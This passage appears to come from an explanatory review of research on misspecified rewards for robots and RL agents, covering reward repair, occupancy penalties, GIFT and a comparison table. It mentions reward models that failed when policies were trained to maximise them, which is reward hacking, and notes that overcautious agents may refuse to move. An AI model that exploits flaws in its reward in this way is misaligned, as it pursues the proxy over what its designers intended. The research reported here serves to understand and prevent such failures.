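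For larger tasks, they remove the shaping part of the ordinary reward and then train with a standard penalty. On eight tasks, average return rose by 17.6% with one penalty and 39.0% with another. These returns are measured with the *original* reward, so they mainly show that training went better. In a more direct test, they perturbed the reward during training. For a simulated walker under the largest perturbation, the return improved from −260 to −188, but both returns are negative, so the walker still did badly. Adding the discarded part back in stages steadily lowered the return, which supports the explanation.

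### Relating new objects to familiar ones

A robot that distrusts everything new can't do much with new objects. In *GIFT* (March 2026), Amin, Dennler and Bobu try to extend a learned reward to such objects. If a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, the learned reward may amount to "pack the paintbrush", which doesn't help the robot with modelling clay.

GIFT gives a language model descriptions of the person's demonstrations and of ordinary movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. The model infers what the person was trying to do, for example "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the model decides which of them serve that purpose. GIFT then calculates the reward with the same reward function as before, but treats clay as a paintbrush and ignores a toothbrush as irrelevant.

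In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, the researchers measured how often the reward picked the attempt a person would prefer. GIFT beat the best alternative by 7% in the two simpler tasks and 20% in the two harder ones. Matching objects by appearance tended to wrongly pair a paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching by name wrongly paired it with a toothbrush. GIFT also chose suitable objects in two tasks on a real robot arm.

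These tests used the reward only to rank existing attempts, not to train a policy. The reward models for Reacher and Feeding were also accurate, but they failed when a policy was trained to maximise them. GIFT also has no way to abstain when its inference is uncertain. If the language model infers "pack painting supplies" instead, the robot will leave the clay behind without flagging any uncertainty.

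### What each method needs to know

All of these methods replace a perfect reward with some other knowledge:

| Method | What it needs in advance | When that is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The training environment, and candidates that include something close to the true reward | The features don't capture what matters |
| Active inverse reward design | The same, plus a designer who can compare rewards | The issue never arises in the training environment |
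| Occupancy penalty | A good reference policy and an estimate of the proxy's correlation | Nobody does the task well yet |
| Reward repair | Judgements of whole attempts, and a policy for contrast | Attempts are too long or technical to judge |
| Worst-case training | A set of plausible rewards that contains the true one | Nobody knows how wrong the proxy might be |
| GIFT | Demonstrations and descriptions of objects in words | The robot has only camera images, or the purpose is ambiguous |

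Designers could use the occupancy penalty if they have a competent human operator to imitate. If they have only a clumsy controller but plenty of human judgement, they would do better to repair the reward. Neither judgements nor questions help with dangers that never occur in training, so the agent has to fall back on caution.

Caution only works if the agent has a safe alternative. Lavaland usually has a dirt path around the lava, so a robot that avoids anything unfamiliar can still reach its target. If every path crossed unfamiliar ground, a robot that compared each option with staying put would tend not to move. Staying put is not always safe, for example for a car in the middle of a junction.
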